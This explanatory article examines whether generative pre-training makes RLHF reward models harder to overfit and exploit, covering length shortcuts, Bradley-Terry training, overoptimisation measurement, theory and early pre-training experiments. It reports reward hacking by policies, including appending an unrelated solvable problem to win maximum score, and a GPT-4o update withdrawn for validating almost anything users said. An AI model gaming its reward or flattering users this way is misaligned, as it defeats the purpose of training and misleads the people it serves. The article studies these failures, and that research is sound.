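# Does generative pre-training make reward models harder to overfit and exploit?

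## What the claim is and how it is tested

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements which outputs people prefer, then scores the outputs of another system, usually a language model. Developers build one because people cannot judge every output that a training run produces. The system being trained, called the policy, learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores more highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

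Almost every reward model for text starts as a language model that has already learned to predict the next word across a very large body of writing. This is an example of generative pre-training, which means training a network to predict or reconstruct its inputs, without task labels, before it learns a task. The claim is that a reward model that has first learned to model text or images in general should be less likely to rely on accidental cues in the human judgements, and so should leave a policy fewer errors to exploit.

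Answer length shows what such a cue looks like. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on WebGPT, a public set of about 19,600 human-labelled examples of long answers to questions, and then trained a policy against it. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (word-pieces) to 230. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. Only 2% of the gain survived. They then threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone, up to a target of 156 tokens. The resulting policy beat its starting point in 56% of simulated comparisons, against 58% for the policy with the learned reward. (The simulated judges may themselves favour long answers, as Singhal and colleagues concede.)

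Both the reward model and the policy in that experiment started from Llama-7B, a pre-trained language model, so pre-training does not prevent the problem. It is still unknown whether a reward model without pre-training would have done worse.

### How a reward model is made

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe the standard method in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They took a pre-trained network in the style of GPT-3, fine-tuned it to write summaries, and added a reward head, which is a linear layer with random starting weights that turns the network's internal features into a single number. The pre-trained network is called the base model, and it supplies everything the reward model initially encodes about language.

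The training material is preference data, pairs of outputs with a label for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability: the chance that people prefer output A to output B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training then minimises

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred output − score of the rejected output).

If the preferred summary scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

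This loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores even on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Its gradient is largest on pairs the model ranks wrongly, including those where the label is a mistake. The labels don't record why people preferred an output, and each carries at most one bit of information. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, which amount to at most about eight kilobytes of labels for training a network with up to 6.7 billion parameters. The labels leave much of the model's scoring undetermined, and the model's starting point can affect that part.

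### Overfitting, shortcuts and exploitation

Writers on reward models often run together three failures that call for different tests.

A reward model overfits when it fits accidents of the particular labels it was trained on. Preference labels contain many such accidents. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Overfitting will show up on held-out data, meaning pairs from the same source that were not used in training. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports that the reward model quickly overfitted when trained for several passes over the data, and held-out loss clearly worsened, so the team stopped after one pass.

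A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label but isn't what the label is meant to measure. Held-out data from the same source will not expose it, because the cue works there too, so finding it takes a test designed for the purpose. Always choosing the longer answer gives the right verdict on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, and the reward model of Singhal and colleagues was right on 61.5%. When they rebalanced the training data so that length no longer favoured either side, accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. On a set of technical questions, the same change reduced accuracy from 70% to 61.9%, so there the model could learn something besides length. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small improvements to summaries and checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. Over all edits, their larger model did so 82.8% of the time, nearly matching human judges at 84.1%. When the improvement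 shortened the summary, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the humans.

A policy exploits a reward model when it finds the model's remaining errors and produces more of them. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained policies on mathematics against reward models that write out their verdicts. Some policies learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that they could solve. Without rules on answer format, the reward model gave the whole response the maximum score, and training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps with two of the reward models.

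A reward model can pass a held-out test almost perfectly and still fail in this last way. Suppose it gives one output in a thousand an absurdly high score and ranks all the others correctly. Only about two held-out pairs in a thousand contain such an output, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 405, the chance of drawing at least one overscored output is 1 − 0.999^405, or about one in three. Such an output is always selected when it is present, so the scoring error determines about a third of the final answers.

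Real reward models show a milder version of this. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the ground truth and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it. A proxy's accuracy predicted how well the resulting policy scored against the ground truth, with a rank correlation of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

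Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the answer-only judges produced the better policy, as scored by a larger reference model. This reversal calls for some caution because the two kinds of judge also differed in training method, the reference model was itself an answer-only judge, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

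Whether pre-training makes reward models harder to exploit depends on why exploitation happens, which is in dispute. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls over-optimisation (raising the score so far that real quality stops rising or starts to fall) a problem of measurement, not generalisation. His main example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because it validated almost anything users told it. Part of its reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) attribute most of the decline in quality late in optimisation to outputs drifting away from the reward model's training data. If drift is the cause, better features from pre-training could plausibly help. But if the labels favour flattery, a reward model that learns them accurately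 will reward flattery too, however it was pre-trained.

### Which comparisons can test the claim

The most direct test trains two reward models with the same architecture on the same preference data, one from pre-trained weights and one from random weights. Any difference in how far a policy can exploit them comes from pre-training. But the random-start model may learn almost nothing. Even with pre-trained networks, Gao and colleagues saw very little improvement over chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and a network that must also learn language from the preference labels would presumably need far more. A policy trained on a nearly random score will do badly, but its failure would be little evidence that the reward model had learned shortcuts. A fair test would match the two models on held-out accuracy before optimising against them. Nobody appears to have published such a test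 for large language reward models.

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by comparing more pre-training with less. They can take successive checkpoints from one pre-training run, with architecture and size fixed, and build a reward model on each. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies this design to policies. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model, on the same outputs with the same random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the following stage. On one set of outputs, the average gains were 4.5 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. Evidently a small difference in earlier training can matter a lot. Comparing checkpoints can show whether a benefit grows with pre-training, but not what happens without any. Later stages also often change the kind of text as well as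 the amount.

Another approach uses the same base model throughout but varies how much fine-tuning can overwrite its pre-trained features. Researchers can protect these features by freezing the lower layers, or by training the network to keep predicting text while it learns to score. If the protected version resists exploitation better, the pre-trained features probably contribute to that resistance. But freezing also leaves fewer weights to adjust, which alone can limit overfitting, so a frozen network with random features would be the natural control.

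Most of the available evidence comes from comparing one base model with another. Although easy to run, these comparisons are hard to interpret because the two models usually differ in size, training text and later fine-tuning all at once. When a larger model makes a better reward model, the cause could be its size or its pre-training. Such comparisons can also show little difference. The InstructGPT team, for example, got similar results whether its reward model started from plain GPT-3 or from a version fine-tuned on demonstrations. Both starting points had been through the same generative pre-training, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of removing it.

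All four comparisons concern the reward model, but effects on it are easily confused with effects on the policy, since both commonly start from the same network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) started both from one network but then trained them separately. The team had hoped that a shared network would keep the reward model strong enough to resist the policy, but several attempts failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 samples to learn from and the policy had 2 million episodes. Pre-training may reduce the number of errors in the reward model, and it may also make the policy less likely to run into those errors. A pre-trained policy starts out writing ordinary text, and many set-ups penalise it for moving away from that start. An experiment that changes both networks together cannot tell these effects apart, so a test of the reward model has to hold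 the policy fixed.

### How researchers measure robustness

The easier measure is out-of-distribution accuracy, which is how often the reward model agrees with people on pairs from a source it was not trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). Relying on a shortcut specific to Reddit would have lowered the model's accuracy on the news summaries, but this test could miss a shortcut that works on both sources, such as length.

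*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) stresses that accuracy always depends on which pairs go into the test. During training the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which may be quite unlike those in a benchmark. Wen and colleagues tried testing on outputs from the model that would be optimised, but this did not consistently predict policy quality any better. The quality of the outputs mattered more. For reinforcement learning, the most informative pairs compared a very good output with a middling one, which is roughly the range of quality a policy reaches as it improves.

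A more telling test is to optimise policies against the reward model and have people judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues did this with a series of policies, each optimised harder than the last against the same reward model. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. Ideally, every reward model would be tested this way, but doing so is expensive. The test also has limits. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the result depends on many choices in the policy training, and that human approval is both the training signal and the test, so mistakes that people miss in training can also go unnoticed in the test.

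Gao and colleagues made the experiment affordable by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its outputs with both models. As optimisation continues, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold reward typically rises, flattens and then falls. The fall is later and more gradual for larger proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this method, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

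The gold model could bias a comparison between pre-trained and randomly initialised proxies because it is itself pre-trained, in Gao and colleagues' case from the same GPT-3 family as the proxies. A pre-trained proxy might agree with it because the two share errors from pre-training, which would make a randomly initialised proxy look worse than it is. Anthropic's variant, which Lambert describes, splits human preference data in half, trains a reward model on each half, optimises against one and scores with the other. This will catch overfitting to particular labels but miss any shortcut present in both halves.

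These experiments plot reward against the amount of optimisation, and the usual yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it began. For best-of-n there is a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking all possible outputs by proxy score, with each output's position u running from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1. The best of n draws is more likely to land near the top, with density n·u^(n−1). KL divergence is the average, over best-of-n draws, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which here is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 405, log n is 6.00 and (n − 1)/n is 0.998, so the KL divergence is about 5. Reaching a much larger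 KL divergence takes far more samples, and even the 60,000 in Gao and colleagues' largest run raise it only to about 10.

The formula gives only an upper limit on the true divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely, for which the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when every output has a probability far below 1/n², which is about six in a million for n = 405. Long answers will usually meet that condition, unlike one-word answers.

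KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparisons across optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning requires a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Comparing two reward models at equal KL therefore requires using the same optimisation method for both.

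## Theoretical arguments for and against a regularising effect

Many different reward models can fit the same preference labels about equally well. Regularisation steers training towards some of these models over others, in the hope that they will do better on new data. This is usually done by adding a penalty to the loss, such as one that grows with the size of the weights. Pre-training changes only where training starts, but several theorists have argued that this can have a similar effect. Their arguments come from work on classification and regression, and each depends on an assumption that may not hold for reward models.

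### The starting point as a prior

Gradient descent moves a network's weights downhill on the loss, so where training ends depends on where it began. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, formalise this by dividing the space of possible weights into basins of attraction, R_1, R_2 and so on. Training that starts inside a basin ends at the bottom of it. A randomly initialised network starts in basin R_k with probability r_k, and pre-training changes that probability to π_k. If v_k is the volume of the basin, pre-training amounts to a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before any labels arrive:

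P(θ) = π_k / v_k, for weights θ in basin R_k.

Without pre-training, r_k takes the place of π_k. The matching penalty is −log P(θ), which is high in basins where training rarely starts.

Suppose there are only two basins, equal in volume. Networks that start in one learn to score answers by quality, and networks that start in the other learn to score them by length. If a random start lands in the quality basin 10% of the time, that basin's penalty is higher than the other's by log 9, or about 2.2. If pre-training raises the chance to 90%, the quality basin's penalty is lower than the other's by the same amount. Both solutions might fit the training labels equally well, and then the loss would not correct a start in the length basin.

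The penalty is the same everywhere inside a basin, so it doesn't affect how the weights are updated while fine-tuning stays there. The whole effect comes from the choice of basin and lasts only if fine-tuning doesn't leave it. Erhan and colleagues expected fine-tuning to stay because pre-training makes the weights larger, which in the networks of the time made the loss surface more uneven and harder to cross. They compare pre-training with early stopping, which limits how far the weights can move from their starting values. The InstructGPT team in effect used both, since its reward model started from GPT-3 and trained for a single pass over the data.

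Erhan and colleagues call their formalisation "just an illustration" because they have no formula for π_k or v_k. It also gives no reason to expect that pre-training favours good basins. They say that pre-training helps only as far as learning P(X), the distribution of the inputs, helps with learning P(Y|X), the probability of a label given an input. For a reward model, X is text and Y is a human preference, so by their account pre-training helps only as far as learning to predict text helps a network learn what people prefer.

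### How much the labels can determine

Generative pre-training might make reward models harder to overfit because text contains far more information than preference labels do. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, point out that each example constrains a network's weights by at most the number of bits in the label if the network learns only to predict labels, but by the number of bits in the input if it learns to model the inputs. A network that models its inputs can therefore have many more parameters without overfitting.

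Preference labels carry far less information than text. At one bit each, 40,000 comparisons supply at most 5 kilobytes, and less when labellers disagree. Researchers in the summarisation project agreed with each other 73% of the time. If each erred independently and equally often on every pair, their error rate was about 16%. A label with that error rate carries only about 0.36 bits about the correct verdict, so 40,000 such labels supply less than 2 kilobytes. If we assume for illustration that each token of text carries one bit, two 100-token answers carry 200 bits, and the text of the same 40,000 pairs comes to a megabyte. On that assumption, the 3,896 billion tokens of OLMo-2-7B's pre-training come to nearly 490 gigabytes.

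In the lecture slides *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues argue that a pre-trained network has already found its features by modelling the inputs, so during fine-tuning the labels should only need to adjust those features slightly to put the boundary between categories in the right place. They acknowledge that many of the features will be useless for any particular task, but argue that the useful ones will be much more useful than raw inputs.

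That reply is less reassuring for reward models. Along with good features, pre-training probably gives a language model features for an answer's length, tone, formatting and apparent confidence. Any of these might correlate with the preference labels by accident, and fine-tuning can then train the reward model to use it as a shortcut.

### When learning about inputs helps with labels

Counting bits measures how much there is to learn from the inputs, but not whether any of it helps predict the label. Hinton and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, something in the world causes both an image and its label, as when a cow in a field leads to a photograph and the word "cow". The image carries much more information about the scene than the word does, so it makes sense to learn from images what is in the world and attach labels afterwards. In the second, the label depends directly on the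 pixels, for example on whether the number of dark pixels is even. Learning what images usually look like would then be of little use for predicting the label.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, turn the favourable case into a theorem. They suppose that a hidden representation z links the input to the label, so that anyone who knew z would learn nothing more about the label from the input. Their algorithm estimates the relation between inputs and z from m unlabelled examples, freezes that estimate, and then learns to predict labels from n labelled examples. Its error beyond that of the best possible predictor is at most of order

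√(C_Φ/m) + √(C_Ψ/n).

Here C_Φ measures how complex the possible representations are, and C_Ψ measures how complex the possible predictors built on top of them are. Learning from labels alone gives a limit of √(C/n), where C is the complexity of the two together. For example, if C_Φ is a million, C_Ψ is 100, C is roughly their sum, m is 10 billion and n is 40,000, the limit is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 with pre-training and about 5 without it. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors. Because they are upper limits, the theorem gives pre-training a better guarantee but doesn't prove that learning from labels alone must do badly.

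The theorem needs what Ge and colleagues call an informative condition. A model that gets the distribution of inputs right must also get the relation between inputs and z approximately right, apart from differences that the predictor can undo, such as swapping the names of two clusters. Without this condition, pre-training can be useless. In their counterexample, the inputs x are pure Gaussian noise and z = Ax, where A is an unknown matrix. The inputs have the same distribution whatever A is, so no amount of unlabelled data can reveal A.

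In a reward model, z would have to include whatever makes one answer better than another. Predicting text well surely requires some grasp of grammar and topic, but it less obviously requires separating true statements from false ones that people often repeat, since a good model of text has to predict both.

Another argument, which goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), is that unlabelled inputs shouldn't help at all when the inputs cause the labels. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of theoretical results, gives a medical illustration. Symptoms are effects of an illness, so unlabelled records of symptoms may reveal something about the illness. But if the features are causes of the illness, and the process that produces them is independent of the mechanism by which they make people ill, then knowing how common each cause is reveals nothing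 about that mechanism. Under this assumption, P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X), and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) concludes that using unlabelled data to improve predictions should be "futile".

Preference labels seem to be on the unfavourable side of this division, because the content of the two answers causes the labeller's verdict. Taken strictly, the argument implies that pre-training on text cannot help a reward model.

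But the causal argument's assumptions fit preference data badly. The 2012 paper covers only cases with no hidden common causes, whereas people's knowledge and tastes affect both what they write and how they judge other people's writing. Pre-training text also includes reviews, corrections and arguments about which answers are good, so a network that learns to predict it learns something about human judgements. The causal argument is more convincing for preferences that don't appear in ordinary writing, such as a company's private rules for its labellers, where pre-training probably helps little.

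### Fewer labels, at a price

Modelling the inputs can also reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared two ways of fitting the same kind of linear classifier. Naive Bayes, the generative method, estimates how each feature is distributed within each class, treating the features as independent given the class, and picks the class that best accounts for the input. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, adjusts its weights to predict the label directly.

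With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes, because it finds the best linear classifier, while naive Bayes finds only the one its assumptions imply. With limited data, naive Bayes can have the lower error. For n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, while under certain conditions naive Bayes needs a number proportional to log n. Under those conditions, going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the number of examples logistic regression needs by about a thousand, but only about doubles the number naive Bayes needs.

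The logarithm appears because naive Bayes estimates its 2n probabilities separately. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of examples, so doubling the number of features requires only a fixed number of extra examples. Small errors in all n features could still add up and change the predicted class, so the result holds only under certain conditions, for example if a fixed share of the features carry information about the class and the features are independent given the class. Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 datasets. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples and logistic regression usually caught up as the number grew, with exceptions mainly among the smallest datasets.

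Ng and Jordan's result applies most directly to generative classifiers, which model the input separately for each label. An ordinary reward model is a hybrid, since it first learns to model text without preference labels and is then trained discriminatively with them. It might keep some of a generative model's advantage when labelled examples are few, and fine-tuning might correct the generative model's mistaken assumptions, but the theorems don't establish this.

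They also don't cover shortcuts, since they concern error on new data from the same source. Naive Bayes can even increase reliance on shortcuts. If given an answer's word count, sentence count and paragraph count, it would treat them as independent evidence, even though all three measure length.

### Fine-tuning in few dimensions

A network with hundreds of millions of weights can learn a new task from a few thousand examples without badly overfitting, provided that it starts from pre-trained weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, suggest that this is because fine-tuning has so little left to do. They kept the pre-trained weights θ_0 fixed and trained only d new numbers, θ_d, which a fixed random projection P spreads across all the weights:

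θ = θ_0 + P(θ_d).

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters, d, that reaches 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. One task, MRPC, uses about 3,700 sentence pairs labelled for whether the two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, a language model pre-trained to fill in missing words, needed only 207 parameters for this task, while BERT-Base, a smaller model, needed 1,608.

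These two models differ in more than the amount of pre-training, so Aghajanyan and colleagues also pre-trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily during pre-training. Checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension had higher test accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

They connect the two findings with a bound. For m labelled examples, with high probability,

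true error ≤ training error + a term of order √(d/m).

With d = 207 and m = 3,700, √(d/m) is about 0.24. If d were 300 million, roughly the number of weights in a large network of that time, √(d/m) would be about 285, which gives no information about an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

The bound covers only training in the random subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and Aghajanyan and colleagues leave proving that it moves in similarly few dimensions to future work. The 90% standard is also lenient for preference data. The WebGPT reward model of Singhal and colleagues was right on 61.5% of pairs, and 90% of that is 55.4%, slightly less than the 55.7% that comes from always choosing the longer answer. An intrinsic dimension measured this way on WebGPT could therefore be the number of dimensions needed to learn to prefer longer answers.

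A low dimension makes it harder for a network to memorise thousands of accidental labels, so the argument against overfitting in the narrow sense is fairly good. It is much weaker against shortcuts, because a rule such as "longer is better" may need only one dimension, and the bound, like Ng and Jordan's result, applies only to new data from the same source.

### An example with quality and length

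None of the arguments so far deals directly with a policy that searches for errors. An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows how a prior affects that search. Suppose that a reward model scores each answer as

score = w_q × quality + w_l × length,

and that in every training pair one answer is better by one unit and also longer by one unit. People choose this answer 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model the two scores must then differ by 2, because σ(2) is about 0.88. The data therefore fix w_q + w_l = 2 and reveal nothing about how to divide the 2 between the weights. A million more pairs of the same kind would not help.

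A prior has to determine how the total of 2 is split between w_q and w_l. If each weight has a Gaussian prior centred on zero, with variance 4 for w_q and 1 for w_l, the most probable weights are the pair with that total that minimises w_q²/4 + w_l². This makes w_q four times w_l, so w_q is 1.6 and w_l is 0.4.

Pre-training could produce a prior like this without anyone specifying it. Suppose the base model's features represent a unit of quality as 2 and a unit of length as 1. The features stay fixed while a reward head, whose weights start at zero, learns by gradient descent. The head's weight on quality then grows twice as fast as its weight on length. Because the quality feature's values are also twice as large, a unit of quality affects the score four times as much as a unit of length.

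Now let a policy optimise the score. In training, length and quality rose together, but the policy can change one without the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking in these terms, as optimisation that moves into regions where the preference data hardly constrain the reward. If the policy gives up 2 units of quality it loses 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 points, and each added unit of length brings back 0.4. Once it adds more than 8 units of length, it scores higher with worse answers. Other priors move that threshold:

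| Prior variances (quality, length) | Resulting weights (quality, length) | Added length that cancels the loss of 2 units of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1.6 and 0.4 | 8 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.4 and 1.6 | 0.5 |

All three reward models have the same accuracy on pairs like those in the training data, so a held-out test could not distinguish them. The good prior delays exploitation but does not prevent it, since a policy that can keep adding length will eventually increase its reward by doing so. Delay may still be enough in practice. If a KL penalty or a length limit keeps the policy from adding more than 5 units, then under the good prior this trade lowers its reward by 1.2 points, and training will not favour it. With the variances swapped, half a unit of length cancels the loss, so a base model whose features favour the shortcut is worse than a neutral one.

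Real preference data contain more than one such cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues, so correcting for one can redirect optimisation to another, and that flattery and expressed confidence are the most likely replacements when the correction is for length. The example shows this on a small scale if confidence is added as a third feature that always rises with the other two and has a prior variance of 1. The weights become 1.33 for quality and 0.33 each for length and confidence. If a developer then forces the weight on length to zero, the weight on quality rises to 1.6, but the weight on confidence also rises, to 0.4.

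### Four predictions

If these arguments are right, pre-training should help most when labels are few or noisy. In the version with two features, if people care only about quality, the correct weights are 2 and 0. Some new pairs, in which the better answer is shorter, provide an estimate of w_q = 2 that is exactly as certain as the prior. The good prior then gives w_q = 1.8, and the prior with swapped variances gives 1.2. With ten times as many new pairs, the figures are 1.96 and 1.85, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

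Erhan and colleagues disagree, arguing that the benefit need not shrink even when labelled data are plentiful, because the earliest training examples have the most influence over which basin the network ends up in, and later examples cannot easily move it out. Their experiments, on small image-recognition networks, are part of the evidence for this. The example suggests that a benefit might also last because more labels weaken the influence of the prior only if they separate quality from the shortcut, so if the better answer is always the longer one, the prior matters as much after a million labels as after a thousand.

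A second prediction is that the benefit will disappear if fine-tuning overwrites the pre-trained features. Ge and colleagues' theorem applies to a frozen representation, Aghajanyan and colleagues' bound applies to training within a small subspace, and the basin argument applies only while the weights stay in the basin where they started. In the example, if fine-tuning made the length feature as strong as the quality feature before the reward head settled, the weights would be 1 and 1 and the advantage would be gone. Reward models should therefore be harder to exploit when developers protect the features, and easier to exploit after training with high learning rates or many passes over the labels.

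Pre-training should also give no protection against a shortcut that is as easy to read from the features as the quality people want. Length is probably one such shortcut, because a language model has to keep track of position in a text, whereas factual accuracy on an obscure subject is presumably much harder to read. Even without that protection, a pre-trained model could still outperform a randomly initialised one that can detect length but barely detect quality. The benefit of pre-training should vary between shortcuts, so an average over many kinds of error could hide it.

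Finally, reward models from the same pre-training run should share errors, because they share a prior. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of language models, differ systematically in the values they favour, and that these differences match differences in the probabilities the underlying language models assign to words. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

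Shared errors limit what developers can gain by averaging several reward models. Five models with the same prior and the same kind of data would each give length a weight of about 0.4, and so would their average. Averaging reduces errors that differ between models, such as those from the random initialisation of the reward head. To reduce errors inherited from pre-training, developers would need reward models from different pre-training runs, and even those may share errors if the runs used much the same text.

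## Early experiments on unsupervised pre-training

Erhan and colleagues based their view that pre-training remains useful even when labels are plentiful on experiments with small image classifiers, part of a line of work that ran from 2006 to 2010. These experiments directly compared pre-trained with random starting weights, a comparison that is missing for large language reward models. In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues (2007) recall that networks with more than one or two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) generally did no better than shallower ones at the time, and often did worse. This was probably because gradient descent from random weights got stuck in poor solutions. Generative pre-training, then called unsupervised pre-training, offered a way to avoid this.

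### Training one layer at a time

In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh built a deep network out of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine has a layer of visible units, which hold the input, and a layer of hidden units, with a weight on every connection between the two layers and no connections within a layer. Given an input v, hidden unit j switches on with probability

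σ(c_j + Σ_i W_ij v_i),

where W_ij is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, and c_j is a constant for that hidden unit.

In the simplest version of the training procedure, the machine takes an image, samples its hidden units, uses them to reconstruct the image through the same weights, and samples the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Each weight then changes in proportion to

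⟨v_i h_j⟩ with the image − ⟨v_i h_j⟩ with the reconstruction,

where ⟨v_i h_j⟩ is how often visible unit i and hidden unit j are on together. A weight therefore grows if its two units coincide more often for real images than for reconstructions. The rule needs no labels.

Once the first layer has learned, its weights stay fixed, and the activities of its hidden units become the input to a second machine of the same kind. The second machine's hidden units feed a third, and so on. The procedure is "greedy" because each layer learns without regard to the layers added above it later.

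Hinton and his co-authors tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Their network had three hidden layers, of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. It misclassified 2.49% of the test images after layer-by-layer training and 1.25% after long fine-tuning. The best comparable networks trained only to predict labels misclassified about 1.5%. But this result doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the final network was a generative classifier. Its top layer modelled image features and labels together, and fine-tuning continued to train it to generate both.

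Bengio and colleagues fine-tuned on labels instead, which is closer to how developers make reward models. They also showed that a simpler building block, the auto-encoder, could replace the Boltzmann machine. An auto-encoder computes hidden activities from its input, reconstructs the input from them, and learns by reducing the reconstruction error. After stacking several such layers, the experimenter adds a new output layer and trains the whole network to predict labels. A reward head on a language model has the same function as that output layer.

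In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues predicted the next month's return on cotton futures from 13 averages of past returns. A deep network without pre-training had a test error of 43.0%. Pre-training reduced this to 35.8% when the Boltzmann machine treated the inputs as continuous quantities. It did not help when the Boltzmann machine treated them as probabilities of on/off units, which describes financial returns poorly, and test error was 45.0%. With continuous inputs, pre-training also reduced training error from 45.2% to 35.7%, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that pre-training mostly helps optimisation.

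### Separating three explanations

Erhan and colleagues tested that conclusion against two other explanations. Pre-training might simply leave the weights at a convenient scale for gradient descent. It might make optimisation easier, so that fine-tuning reaches a lower training loss. Or it might act as a regulariser, leading fine-tuning to solutions that do better on new data even if their training loss is no lower.

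Erhan and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with one to five hidden layers of 400, 800 or 1,200 units. They pre-trained these with either Boltzmann machines or denoising auto-encoders, which learn to reconstruct an image after a random subset of its pixels has been set to zero. Earlier studies had used only a handful of random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's random starting weights. Erhan and colleagues used 10 seeds to choose learning rates and other settings, then ran up to 400 more. Pre-training used the same digit images as the labelled phase, so any benefit on MNIST came from learning to model those images and not from seeing extra ones. A language model's pre-training, by contrast, also supplies a vast amount of new text.

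To test the effect of scale, they pre-trained a network, recorded the distribution of weights in each layer, and drew new weights at random from those distributions. The new weights had the same range of sizes as the pre-trained ones but none of the learned patterns. Average test errors were as follows, with standard deviations of about 0.1 percentage points:

| Starting weights | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
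|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 1.81% | 1.77% |
| Random weights with pre-trained sizes | 1.94% | 1.69% |
| Pre-trained weights | 1.41% | 1.37% |

Pre-training reduced the number of errors on the 10,000 test images by about 40 at either depth. Copying the sizes of the weights reproduced little or none of that improvement.

To separate optimisation from regularisation, Erhan and colleagues compared the test losses of pre-trained and randomly initialised networks at equal training loss. They recorded both losses after every pass through the data, for 400 networks of each kind at each depth from one to three layers. If pre-training only helped gradient descent to reach a lower training loss, the two kinds of network should have the same test loss when their training losses are equal. At equal training loss, the pre-trained networks had consistently lower test loss. With one hidden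 layer they also reached a lower training loss, which suggests that pre-training helped somewhat with optimisation, but deeper pre-trained networks did not always do so.

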